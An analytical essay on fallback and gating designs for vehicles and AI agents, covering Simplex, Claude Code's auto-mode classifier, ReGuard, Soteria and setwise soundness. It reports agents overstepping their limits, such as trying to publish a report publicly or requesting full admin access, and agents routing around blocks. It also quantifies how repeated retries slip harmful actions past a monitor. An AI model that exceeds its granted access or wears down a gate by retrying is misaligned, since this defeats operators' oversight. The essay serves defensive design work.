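Whether a fallback is safe depends on which hazards are counted, how accurately the state is estimated, and how many systems use their fallbacks at once. In the Simplex proof, the hazards are the set U of unsafe states. If U contains only collisions, it leaves out blocking an ambulance, which was a hazard of Waymo's stops, and running out of fuel, which is a hazard for Tsai and Hariri's car. The proof also assumes that the system knows the true state s, but the Cruise taxi and the Qantas aircraft acted on wrong estimates of it. The function f predicts what happens when only one vehicle uses its fallback. An ambulance can usually get round one taxi stopped at a junction, but it may not get round five. These three limits also apply to fallbacks that software agents improvise.

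Engineers have several replies to these problems, and each works better for some of the cases than for others.

#### Ranked fallbacks

ASTM F3269 calls for designers to rank the fallbacks when there are several. The Cruise taxi could have made an emergency stop, but it wrongly chose to pull over because of its errors about the collision. A ranking therefore needs a default for when the state is uncertain, and the best default is usually the fallback that needs the least information. For a car that has just hit something and stopped, that means staying still. Koopman would require the system to locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, before any movement.

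A ranking with time limits might have helped in the power cut. A car that had waited two minutes for an answer could have moved to the side of the road, but if hundreds of cars looked for a space at the same time, their number would be a new problem for the designers. A ranking would probably have done little for the Qantas flight, because the computers had accepted the false reading as valid and so would not have chosen a different response.

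#### Independent sensors

The Qantas aircraft already had three independent units, two of which were right. The problem was the algorithm that combined their data. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit can't affect it, according to the ATSB's (2011) record of the safety issue. The redesign protects against a single faulty unit, but not against a cause that gives two units the same wrong value.

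Independent evidence helped in the Cruise case, but only after the dragging had begun. The wheel-slip check, which did not depend on tracking the pedestrian, stopped the car before the dragging reached 100 feet. A check that compared the side-impact reading with the camera image before the car moved could have prevented the dragging.

A regional blackout warning reduces the number of requests that Waymo cars send to remote staff, because it gives each car information that it can't get from one dark junction. However, the warning has to reach the car over a network, which a power cut may also disable. More sensors on each car would have shortened the queue for remote staff only if they had also reduced the number of requests.

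#### Testing the fallback as hard as the main function

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s all missed the flaw in the A330's flight control system. More tests of the same kind might have missed it too. If engineers inject pairs of spikes separated by a random interval of up to ten seconds, and the flaw appears only within a 0.05-second window (an invented figure), each test has a 0.5% chance of finding it. An engineer who knows that the computers use the remembered value for 1.2 seconds could test that interval and find the flaw at once. Tests of a fallback should therefore concentrate on the moments when it starts and ends.

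The equivalent test for Cruise would be to run the pull-over with a dummy under the car. Someone would have to think of that scenario in advance, and Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision.

Waymo says its fallback worked during smaller power cuts. In the queue example, a company with 300 cars would also have seen its fallback work, but would have learned very little about what happens with 800. A useful test has to include the full fleet, or a simulation of it, with every car requesting help in the same hour. San Francisco's transport agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and wants companies to test those plans in exercises with the city.

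Those exercises will need more than one scenario. In July 2026, several Waymo cars blocked traffic again during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations and had to be towed. This time the company said their batteries had died in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, so a warning about dark traffic lights would not have helped.

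## What can serve as a safe action for a software agent

Braking a car or levelling an aircraft's wings is a sensible fallback at most moments of a journey. No comparable fallback suits every action of an agent that edits code, moves money and sends messages, and an agent without a ready fallback may improvise one. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which Claude, its language model, tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the report failed to upload to an internal drive. The gate denied the action and asked the user what to do next.

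Publishing the report would have let anyone open it, including the intended readers, and taking the page down later would not have recalled any copies. Keeping the report on the agent's own disk and trying the drive again an hour later would have been slower but safe. A gate should therefore check an agent's improvised fallback as strictly as its first attempt. Only a fallback that designers have examined beforehand can skip that check.

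### Four tests for a digital fallback

A designer can judge a possible fallback by asking whether it is:

- *always available*: the gate can carry it out in every state where the monitor might reject something, even if the disk is full or the network is down;
- *checkable*: someone can establish what it will do, either by proof or with a quick test;
- *reversible*: a person can restore the earlier state, at a known cost;
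- *useful*: the user gets part of what they wanted, or the agent can at least carry on with the job.

Reversibility comes in degrees. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic used the scale to compare ways of supervising the agent, but a designer could use a similar scale to require that a substitute action score well below the action it replaces.

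None of the usual candidates passes every test:

| Fallback | Always available | Checkable | Reversible | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | Yes, if nothing else is changing | Until a deadline passes | Rarely |
| Save a draft instead of sending | Nearly always | Yes | Yes | If someone sends it in time |
| Quarantine instead of deleting | If there is storage space | Yes, by comparing copies | Usually | If the item only had to be out of the way |
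| Narrow the scope | If the action divides into parts | Sometimes | Depends on the action | Often |
| Keep the last verified version | If one exists and still runs | Yes | Yes | If little has changed around it |
| Hand over to a person | If someone is free | No | Depends on the person | Often, after a delay |

A draft works because it stops just before the step that can't be undone. For a payment, the equivalent is a scheduled transfer that the user can still cancel. But suppose an agent tries at 2 a.m. to warn customers about an outage, and the gate saves the warning as a draft. If nobody opens the drafts folder until 9 a.m., the customers go seven hours without a warning, just as they would if the gate had blocked the message.

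In another of Anthropic's internal cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A gate could have narrowed the scope by granting a read-only role instead. This substitution is easy to check because a subset of permissions can't allow anything the full set forbids. Other actions are less safe to narrow. Completing half of a bank transfer, for example, would withdraw money without depositing it, which is worse than completing the whole transfer or none of it.

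Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this kind of narrowing to a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the gate removes that visit from the plan and keeps the other two. It also limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. When conditions get worse, the gate can reduce the robot's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, or the time it may run before the next checkpoint. They use the robot as an illustration in a position paper and report no test. They also acknowledge that a maximally conservative gate could block everything and still count as safe.

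Handing over to a person is the most flexible fallback and the hardest to verify. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. It counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, and one of its cases requires escalation. Each plant's profile defines when a delay becomes unsafe, and the model being evaluated can't shorten the period over which the evaluator looks for consequences. A model that chooses to hold can therefore fail the evaluation if the plant becomes dangerous in the meantime.

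Handing an action to a person is safe only if the person also makes a good decision. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and put a clearly dangerous command in one of the permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A gate that asks a person about every uncertain action would probably get worse decisions than one that uses drafts or quarantine first and asks only about the few remaining cases.

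### When doing nothing is unsafe

In Simplex architecture terms, doing nothing is a fallback whose recoverable set consists of the states that stay acceptable if the agent never acts again. A folder of old files can usually be left alone, but a job that the agent has half finished may not be safe to leave.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database:

1. It stops the old database from accepting orders.
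2. It copies the existing orders to the new one.
3. It connects the website to the new database.
4. It lets the new database accept orders.

If the gate blocks step 3 at 1 a.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., the shop takes no orders for seven hours and, at 40 an hour, misses 280. Reopening the old database would be a much better fallback, because both databases still hold the same orders at that point. After step 4, the databases no longer match. An hour later, the old one would lack the 40 newest orders, so the gate would need a different fallback, such as copying those orders back before reopening it.

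The gate should therefore check the whole migration before step 1, while doing nothing would still do very little harm. Like Black-Box Simplex with its stored plan, the gate would allow each step only if it already had a tested way to finish or undo the job from the resulting state. Writing those recovery steps takes effort, but a careful engineer would want them for a migration run by people too.

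Deadlines cause a similar problem even when the agent has not started anything. If a yearly subscription renews at midnight and the gate blocks the agent from cancelling it at 11.50 p.m., the user pays for another year. The gate can detect this only if it has the deadline. It could then ask the user early in the evening, or cancel if the provider lets customers reinstate a subscription within a few days.

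### Archiving customer records instead of deleting them

Suppose a company asks its agent to tidy a customer database of 120,000 records. The agent proposes to delete 38,000 customers who have not ordered anything for five years. The monitor rejects the command because nobody could undo it, and the gate archives the records instead:

1. It fixes the list of records that the agent's command selects, so that the list can't change during the operation.
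2. It confirms that the archive has enough space.
3. In one transaction (a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail), it copies the records to the archive, compares the copies with the originals, and removes the originals from the live database.
4. It reports to the agent that the records still exist in the archive.

#### What the designer has to prove

Write L for the records in the live database, A for those in the archive, and D for the records the agent wants to delete. After the substitution, the live database should hold L \ D, meaning L without D, and the archive should hold A ∪ D. Since D is part of L,

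(L \ D) ∪ (A ∪ D) = L ∪ A,

so no record has disappeared. The designer has to prove that the code produces exactly these two sets, even if the computer crashes halfway. The proof must also cover linked data. A customer record without its orders and addresses may be useless when someone restores it.

The designer also needs to show separately that the archived records can be restored. If a new customer registers with an archived customer's email address, the database may reject the old record when it is restored. The designer can prove that restoration works immediately after archiving, but the restoration code needs a rule for conflicts that arise later.

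Only people who could read the original records should be able to read the archive. The agent must not be able to delete anything from the archive, or its next cleanup might remove the archive as clutter.

Even with all of this proved, archiving can do harm, because the proof covers only the survival of the data and the agent may have chosen the wrong customers. If 2% of the 38,000 are still active, 760 people may be unable to log in until someone restores their accounts. That is far better than losing the accounts permanently, but the gate should still reject a selection that includes customers who logged in recently.

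#### Which later steps break

The agent planned its later steps on the assumption that the records would be gone. Several of those steps could now go wrong:

- If the agent needed disk space for its next task and the archive is on the same disk, the task still fails.
- If a report counts customers across both databases, its total doesn't fall, and the agent may try the deletion again.
- If the agent emails customers to say that the company has erased their data, the email is false.
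- If a thief copies the archive, the company loses data that it thought it no longer held.

Honest reporting in step 4 prevents some of these failures, because the agent can then drop the email or find disk space elsewhere. If the gate falsely reported a successful deletion, the agent would continue more smoothly at first but make more mistakes later. Designers of edit automata face the same choice when an automaton suppresses an action whose result the program needs.

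The false email is the most serious problem, because in that case deletion was the purpose of the task. If a customer asked the company to erase their data, archiving it doesn't do what they asked. The gate could archive the record for a few days and then erase it after a person confirms, delaying the deletion instead of replacing it. This needs a reliable deadline and someone who responds to it.

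Whether archiving is a good substitute for deletion depends on the deletion's purpose. As a rough example, suppose one deletion in 50 is a mistake, and a mistaken deletion takes 200 hours of work to repair. Letting every deletion run then leads to an average of 4 hours of repair per deletion. Blocking each one and asking a person takes 1 hour. Archiving takes 0.1 hours of later tidying plus 2 hours for each restoration, an average of 0.14 hours. Archiving therefore takes the least time if none of the deletions are erasure requests. If some are, and each one that the gate wrongly archives takes 20 hours to put right, archiving becomes worse than blocking once such requests make up more than about 4% of the deletions.

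These numbers are invented, but the designer of a real gate could estimate them. The agent could also state the purpose of each deletion, so that the gate archives clutter and sends erasure requests to a person. Misra and colleagues already ask for a structured record with each proposed action, covering its reversibility and the available fallback. Because the agent is unverified, the gate should check the stated purpose against the company's own list of erasure requests.

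### The precedent from verified compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler also rearranges the program to make it faster. A mistake in the optimiser can change what the program does without anyone noticing. *Translation validation* guards against this by comparing each optimised program with the original.

In *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, Tristan and Leroy present two such checkers for optimisations that reorder instructions, both proved correct with Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs. *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* describes a similar design inside CompCert, a verified compiler for C. Untrusted programs propose the changes and certified checkers validate them. *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, by Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett, describes a checker for LLVM, a widely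 used set of compiler tools. This checker needs no changes to the optimiser. The lecture slides in the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* describe verified translation validation as promising for existing compilers.

This closely resembles runtime assurance. The optimiser is the unverified component, the checker is the monitor, and the unoptimised code is a natural fallback. Write S for the original code and T for the optimised version. The compiler can output:

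- T, if the checker accepts T as equivalent to S;
- S, if it does not.

If the checker is correct, the output always behaves like S. When the checker accepts T, its correctness proof guarantees that T is equivalent to S, and when it rejects T, the output is S. This holds even if the optimiser is full of bugs.

The compiler could also block by stopping with an error when the checker rejects an optimisation. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct optimisations, independently of each other. The chance that every function passes is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, so a compiler that stops at the first rejection would almost never finish. If it instead keeps the original code for each rejected function, it finishes every time, with about 990 functions optimised and ten slower than they might have been, so developers have little reason to turn off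 the checker.

Some compilers make a related substitution while the program is running. JavaScript engines in web browsers often produce a fast version of some code that relies on an assumption, such as that a variable will always hold a number. If the assumption is wrong, the engine returns to a slower version that doesn't depend on it. To do this, the engine has to convert the state of the half-finished calculation into a form the slower version can continue from. A database migration needs the same kind of conversion when the gate returns from the new database to the old one.

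Unoptimised code passes all four tests. It exists before the optimiser starts, the rest of a verified compiler has been proved correct, nothing is lost by using it, and the user gets the same result more slowly. Software agents rarely have such a good fallback, because their users usually want something to change. The previous version of a website is a safe substitute for a faulty redesign, but not for an update that closes a security hole. The old version may also stop working if the agent has already changed the format of the database. An agent that rewrites code for speed or clarity is the closest match to the compiler, because the old code still works and existing tests can compare it with the new code. However, passing tests is much weaker evidence than a proof that the two are equivalent.

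### Whether ARIA's gatekeeper has a backup

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded the best-known proposal for requiring a mathematical safety proof before powerful AI is used. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls this safeguard a "gatekeeper". AI systems help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. Another AI system searches for a proof that a neural network will meet the specification according to that model. A verified program then checks the proof, and the network goes into use only if the proof passes.

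This workflow approves whole systems before deployment, so it has no step that replaces a single rejected action with a backup. If the proof fails, the workflow blocks the network's deployment, and the checker's error messages or counterexamples can guide further training before a retry. A network that passes should not need correction as long as the model of the world is accurate.

Dalrymple does allow a backup inside the approved system. According to a footnote, such a system may include a run-time module that switches between two neural networks. This is the Simplex arrangement, and the proof would have to cover the switch and both networks. The module is only an example, and the footnote doesn't specify what the second network should do.

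Doing nothing appears in the proposal as a standard of comparison. One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires, in simplified form, that

P(someone is harmed with the agent, but not if the agent does nothing) < 1/10,000.

This definition avoids blaming the agent for harm that would have happened anyway. But it also gives an agent that never acts a probability of exactly zero, because the same inaction can't leave someone both harmed and unharmed. An agent that lets every deadline pass would therefore satisfy the bound. The workflow also calls for specifications of task success, which such an agent would fail, so a designer has to check both the bound and those specifications.

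ARIA has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million from training neural networks to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Its plans include run-time monitoring that compares observations with the model of the environment and flags anomalies. A safety filter also needs a person or system to act on the anomalies it detects.

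Doing nothing would be a poor response to such an anomaly when balancing an electricity grid, one of ARIA's example applications, because supply must always match demand. Grid operators could keep their existing control methods ready as the last verified version. Engineers would still need to show that those methods can take over from whatever state the new controller has left the grid in.

### ReGuard, a fallback that a model learns

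For many tasks nobody has written down a good fallback, but a designer might train a model to find one. ReGuard, a system by Pandya and colleagues, does this for agents that read text descriptions of their surroundings. In the driving test, the text gives the car's position and heading and the distance to each obstacle. Every half second, the agent chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, so it travels five metres between choices.

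ReGuard scores each action by the smallest safety margin that would follow from it. Write z for what the agent has read and done so far, and a for the proposed action. Let ℓ(s₊) be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge after the action. Leaving out random effects, the score is

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s₊), V(z₊)},

where V(z₊) is the next state's safety value from reachability analysis, which equals the highest Q among the actions available there.

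Suppose steering straight leaves the car two metres from an obstacle, but every action after that would put the car half a metre inside it. Then Q = min{2, −0.5} = −0.5. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would accept the action, while ReGuard should reject it.

The same function serves as both monitor and fallback. ReGuard lets the proposed action through if its Q is above zero and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. To learn the function, a language model with about one billion parameters trains in a simulator that reports the real margins. After each step, training moves the model's estimate towards

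(1 − γ)ℓ(s₊) + γ min{ℓ(s₊), highest Q in the next state},

with γ = 0.99. The small weight on the immediate margin makes repeated updates settle on an answer. Training for the driving test took 66 hours on one graphics card.

Pandya and colleagues first let each fallback drive the whole way by itself:

| Fallback | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact position data | 85.2% | 13.2% |
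| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The fallback with exact data approximates the best possible driver, so roughly 13 of the 19 percentage points in ReGuard's failure rate may have been unavoidable from the starting positions. The remaining five or six points come from working with text and from imperfect learning. The two general models were not trained for this task and are older than today's leading models, so the table is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The track was also simple, with two stationary obstacles.

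ReGuard's fallback is learned and has not been verified. The equation for Q describes a correct safety filter, but the trained model only approximates Q, and the researchers don't prove how close the approximation is. Errors are more serious because the monitor and the fallback use the same function. If the model wrongly estimates that the car can fit past an obstacle, the monitor lets the car approach, and the fallback then steers into the same gap. This probably helps explain why ReGuard's monitor overestimated its fallback. A Simplex design avoids the problem by starting from a fallback that has been proved safe.

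Sharing the function lets the monitor act at a time that suits the fallback. The guard that could only stop had a low failure rate, which was misleading for a moving car but would be fair for a file deletion, because a software agent can often stop.

#### A shopping cart with a deadline

The shopping test is closer to what a software agent does. A cart is over a $50 budget, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Doing nothing is unsafe because the order goes ahead over budget. A real gate could block the payment, but the test doesn't include that option.

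ReGuard brought seven of eight starting carts under budget, or 87.5%. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and an unguarded Llama model with eight billion parameters did so for five. With only eight carts, a 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, so the test can't show that ReGuard is better than the unguarded Llama model.

One cart illustrates what the monitor has to detect. It held seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. With n items in the cart and r removals left, the agent can do no better than to keep the n − r cheapest items. The largest margin it can still reach at checkout is therefore

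50 − (total price of the n − r cheapest items).

The margin started at 50 − (14.47 + 16.99) = $18.54. The unguarded Llama model removed the $68.50 item and then the $23.95 item, which left the margin unchanged. It then removed the $14.47 item. The two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together, 99 cents over $50, so the cart could no longer be recovered with the two removals still to go. The final order came to $118.98. A gate would have had to reject the third removal, even though it made the cart cheaper.

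The calculation also provides a verified fallback, which is to always remove the most expensive item. This leaves the cheapest cart, so it works whenever removing items could bring the cart under budget. A programmer could write this rule and prove it correct in an afternoon, while ReGuard trained for 150 hours on this task and has no such proof. The rule ignores which items the user wants most. A learned fallback could in principle consider that, but ReGuard's safety margin measures only the price.

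#### Advice as a fallback

In the last test, instead of steering, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The share of drives that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that followed only advice it considered urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of drives still failed.

The researchers included the correct steering action in ReGuard's instructions, so the test mainly measured whether the advice persuaded the driver. Many failures remained even when the advice was correct, and real people might respond differently from a language model. A software gate that warns a user about a payment has the same weakness. If the user can click past the warning, the gate should also have an action it can take by itself, such as holding the payment until the next morning.

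Training a fallback like ReGuard's also requires a simulator that reports when an action has caused harm, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks don't have one. A company could build a copy of its customer database for training, but the copy would not show how customers react to a wrong email. For the deletion task, archiving is a better choice because engineers can test it on the real system and undo it.

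## Rejecting an action and letting the agent try again

For software agents, the main advantage of letting the agent retry over substituting an action is that no fallback is needed, so nobody has to prove, for example, that archiving loses no records. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes the usual argument that some false interventions are acceptable because an agent can recover from a wrongly refused action, while the harm from a bad one may be permanent. The half-finished database migration is an exception because the delay itself does harm.

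The drawback is that the gate has to judge again after every refusal, and each judgement can be wrong.

### What auto mode does with a rejected action

Claude Code's auto mode relies on retries. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Some actions skip the monitor. They include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything that a narrow rule set by the user allows.
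2. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second language model that acts as the monitor. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.
3. The classifier's first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.
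4. If the second stage also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
5. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user present, the process ends.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview and recommended using it only in isolated environments. In August 2026, the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, which uses the feature, included at least one denial. It says a blocked agent usually finds another way, but doesn't report how often the agent then finishes the task.

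Retrying doesn't help with some actions. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### How much the classifier catches

Anthropic has published four measurements of how often the classifier misses a dangerous action. All four are its own figures or come from tests it arranged.

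| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The first row comes from the study in which people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped six that it had allowed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 17% in the second row is probably a better guide to ordinary mistakes, despite the small sample.

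Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do different work.

These figures point to a problem with step 5, which passes the decision from the classifier to people after three denials in a row. People caught far fewer of the dangerous commands than the classifier did. They may pay more attention to a prompt that follows three denials than to one in a long series of routine requests, but the study didn't test that. Ending the process, as Claude Code does when no user is present, is safer unless the agent has left a job half done.

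### Where the "verifier tax" figure comes from

An often-repeated result suggests that retrying hardly works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because the evidence comes from one study in one narrow domain.

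That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In the gated version, one copy of the model planned, another proposed an action, and a third checked the action against the company's rules. A rejected agent could try up to three times per turn. The table compares this version with the same model acting without a planner or a gate. "Safely" means that the agent completed the task without ever breaking a rule.

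| Model and domain | Completed, no gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed, gate | Completed safely, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was just as rare without the gate, so blocking can't have caused the low figures. These agents were poor at the tasks and nearly always broke a rule when they succeeded.

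The gate caught 94% of rule-breaking proposals from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, but this figure also needs to be read with care. About 97% of the gated agent's successes in that setting still involved a violation, so the two figures probably don't count the same violations. Most of the violations in the shop were identifiers that the agent had invented, such as a customer's name and postcode. The gate had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity, so it would have let many of these through.

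There is also little evidence that the agents began inventing identifiers because the gate had blocked them, since the paper's main example comes from the version with no gate. Sah and colleagues did find low rates of recovery after a block, but the near-zero rate they emphasise in the shop is based on only three rejections for GPT-OSS-20B. A broader comparison is less discouraging, with agents completing 21.3% of tasks that had neither a rejection nor a tool error and 18.7% of tasks with rejections only. They completed 7.7% of tasks with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections and more tool errors, so even these differences may overstate the effect of a rejection.

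More retries would have achieved little. Over 95% of the 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections contained only one rejection, and only 28 episodes reached the limit of three. In those episodes, the gate returned the same reason each time and the agent kept making the same mistake. The experiment then executed the last proposal anyway to keep the conversation going. Only one of the 28 episodes succeeded, so this rule had almost no effect on the results, but a real gate should never approve an action just because the agent has run out of tries.

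The "tax" is the extra computation. The gated version used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Part of the increase came from the planner, which the ungated agent didn't have.

### Better checkers and better ways forward

Sah and colleagues used the same model to propose and check actions. A better checker might have helped, and Nguyen tested one in *VerAct*. When language models verified their own actions, performance got 41% worse, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. In VerAct, the language model proposes actions and a program checks them against explicit rules, such as a limit on medication or spending. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct succeeded in 80.1% and broke none of its constraints, while guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded in 15.4%.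 Ordinary programs are good at dates and sums, so the advantage should be largest for rules that can be written as calculations.

A blocked agent also needs somewhere to go. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give it a plan that a program has checked in advance. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the airline forbids cancellation once any part of the journey has been flown. Soteria proceeds as follows:

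1. Beforehand, a language model translates the airline's policy into formal rules, and people correct them. The researchers spent a few hours on this for each set of tasks.
2. For each request, the agent writes a plan with branches, using ready-made parts for standard procedures.
3. A theorem prover checks that the plan can't get stuck, that it uses each tool correctly, and that every branch obeys the rules. It rejects a plan that cancels without looking up whether the customer has flown, and the agent repairs it. The agent gets up to eight repairs.
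4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If it blocks a call, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain and chooses again.

This is still a retry, because the agent makes the next proposal. The checked plan has a similar role to the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, except that the agent may ignore it. If the theorem prover can't verify the whole plan, the agent uses the best partly verified version and the monitor catches any problems it can.

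He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models. Counting only tasks without violations, Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. The table gives their results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks with files and documents.

| Tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed without violation, no gate | Completed with Soteria, all without violation | Cost per task, no gate | Cost per task, Soteria |
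|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria costs more in conversations because the agent writes a new plan at each turn. But the cost per violation-free success rose only for the airline tasks, from $0.61 without a gate to $0.90 with Soteria. For the shop tasks, it fell from $0.80 to about $0.71.

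The Toolathlon row shows how availability pressure can arise even when a gate works well. Of 43 tasks, the ungated agent finished 13, five of them without a violation. With Soteria, the agent finished eight, all without a violation. The gate added three compliant completions but reduced the total by five, so a user who only wants finished work may ask to have it removed.

In a separate test on the airline tasks, the researchers added the parts one at a time. With a plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks, but only 38% without a violation. Adding the monitor removed every violation and left completion at 62%, so blocking didn't reduce the number of finished tasks when the agent had a plan to return to.

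The absence of violations is weaker evidence that the method helps than the higher completion rates on the airline and shop tasks. The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Agent-C, another system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, comes closer to substitution. It applies the rules while the language model is still writing a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of one that breaks a rule. This resembles a preemptive shield. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of useful work completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey suggests, though nobody has tested this directly, that plain blocking might do worse because agents see few refusals in training, so a refusal puts them in an unfamiliar situation where mistakes lead to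 more mistakes.

### Why repeated tries weaken a gate

Suppose an agent wants to free disk space and proposes to delete a folder that another program is using. The gate's test wrongly approves such a deletion with probability α = 5%. If the gate refuses, the agent proposes a different folder, which is also in use. Wan and colleagues calculate how the risk grows. Each test rejects its folder with probability 1 − α, so if the tests err independently, all k of them reject with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance that at least one bad deletion gets through is

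1 − (1 − α)^k.

If a check has an independent 5% chance of missing each bad action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten tries and 92% in fifty. An agent that keeps proposing different bad actions can get one through even if it isn't hostile.

The risk added by retries depends on how often the tests err together. If all the tests use the same out-of-date list of running programs, they are all right or all wrong, and ten tries are no riskier than one. At the other extreme, if no two tests ever err at the same time, the risk over k tries is kα, where α is the error rate of a single test. With α at 5%, ten tries carry a 50% risk. Wan and colleagues conclude that an error rate measured for single proposals doesn't describe a gate that allows unlimited retries.

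The same formula gives a rough estimate of the risk in auto mode. With a miss rate of 17% and a limit of three denials in a row, an agent that proposes only harmful actions gets one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. If only the limit of twenty denials in a session applied, the probability would be about 98%. The true figures are probably lower, because Anthropic found that most misses came from errors about what the user had consented to, and a classifier that gets this right the first time will often get it right again.

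An agent that responds well to a refusal faces far less risk. Suppose that after each correct denial, only one new proposal in ten is harmful. The chance that a harmful action gets through in three tries is then

0.17 × (1 + 0.083 + 0.083²) ≈ 18.5%,

where 0.083 is the chance that the gate catches one harmful proposal and the agent follows it with another. Two extra tries add only 1.5 percentage points to the original 17%. The instruction to look for a safer path therefore matters as much as the limit on denials, at least if agents follow it.

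### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to decide what is safe before the agent chooses. For the disk, the gate first lists folders that nobody is using, with at most a 5% chance that the list contains any mistake. The agent can then make any number of proposals, and the gate rejects any folder not on the list. Because every try depends on the same list, the chance of a harmful deletion stays at or below 5%.

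They call this property *setwise soundness* and prove that a gate's guarantee holds for every possible agent if and only if the gate has it. Consider an agent that knows the true state and always picks the worst action on the list. It does harm exactly when the list contains a harmful action, so its chance of doing harm equals the chance that the list contains one. A guarantee that covers this agent covers every other agent, including a new version that the operator installs halfway through the job.

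The gate has to be stricter to achieve this. With ten folders in use and independent tests, each test may miss only about 0.5% of the time, because 1 − 0.995^10 is roughly 5%. A stricter test leaves more unused folders off the list, so false interventions increase. Wan and colleagues give a similar example for measurements. If a gate relies on 13 independent readings, each with a 95% margin of error, all 13 are within their margins only 51% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires margins almost 50% wider.

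They recommend confining chance to the estimate of the current state. The gate works out a set C of states that might be the true one, and certifies an action only if it is safe in all of them:

A_common(C) = the actions that are safe in every state in C.

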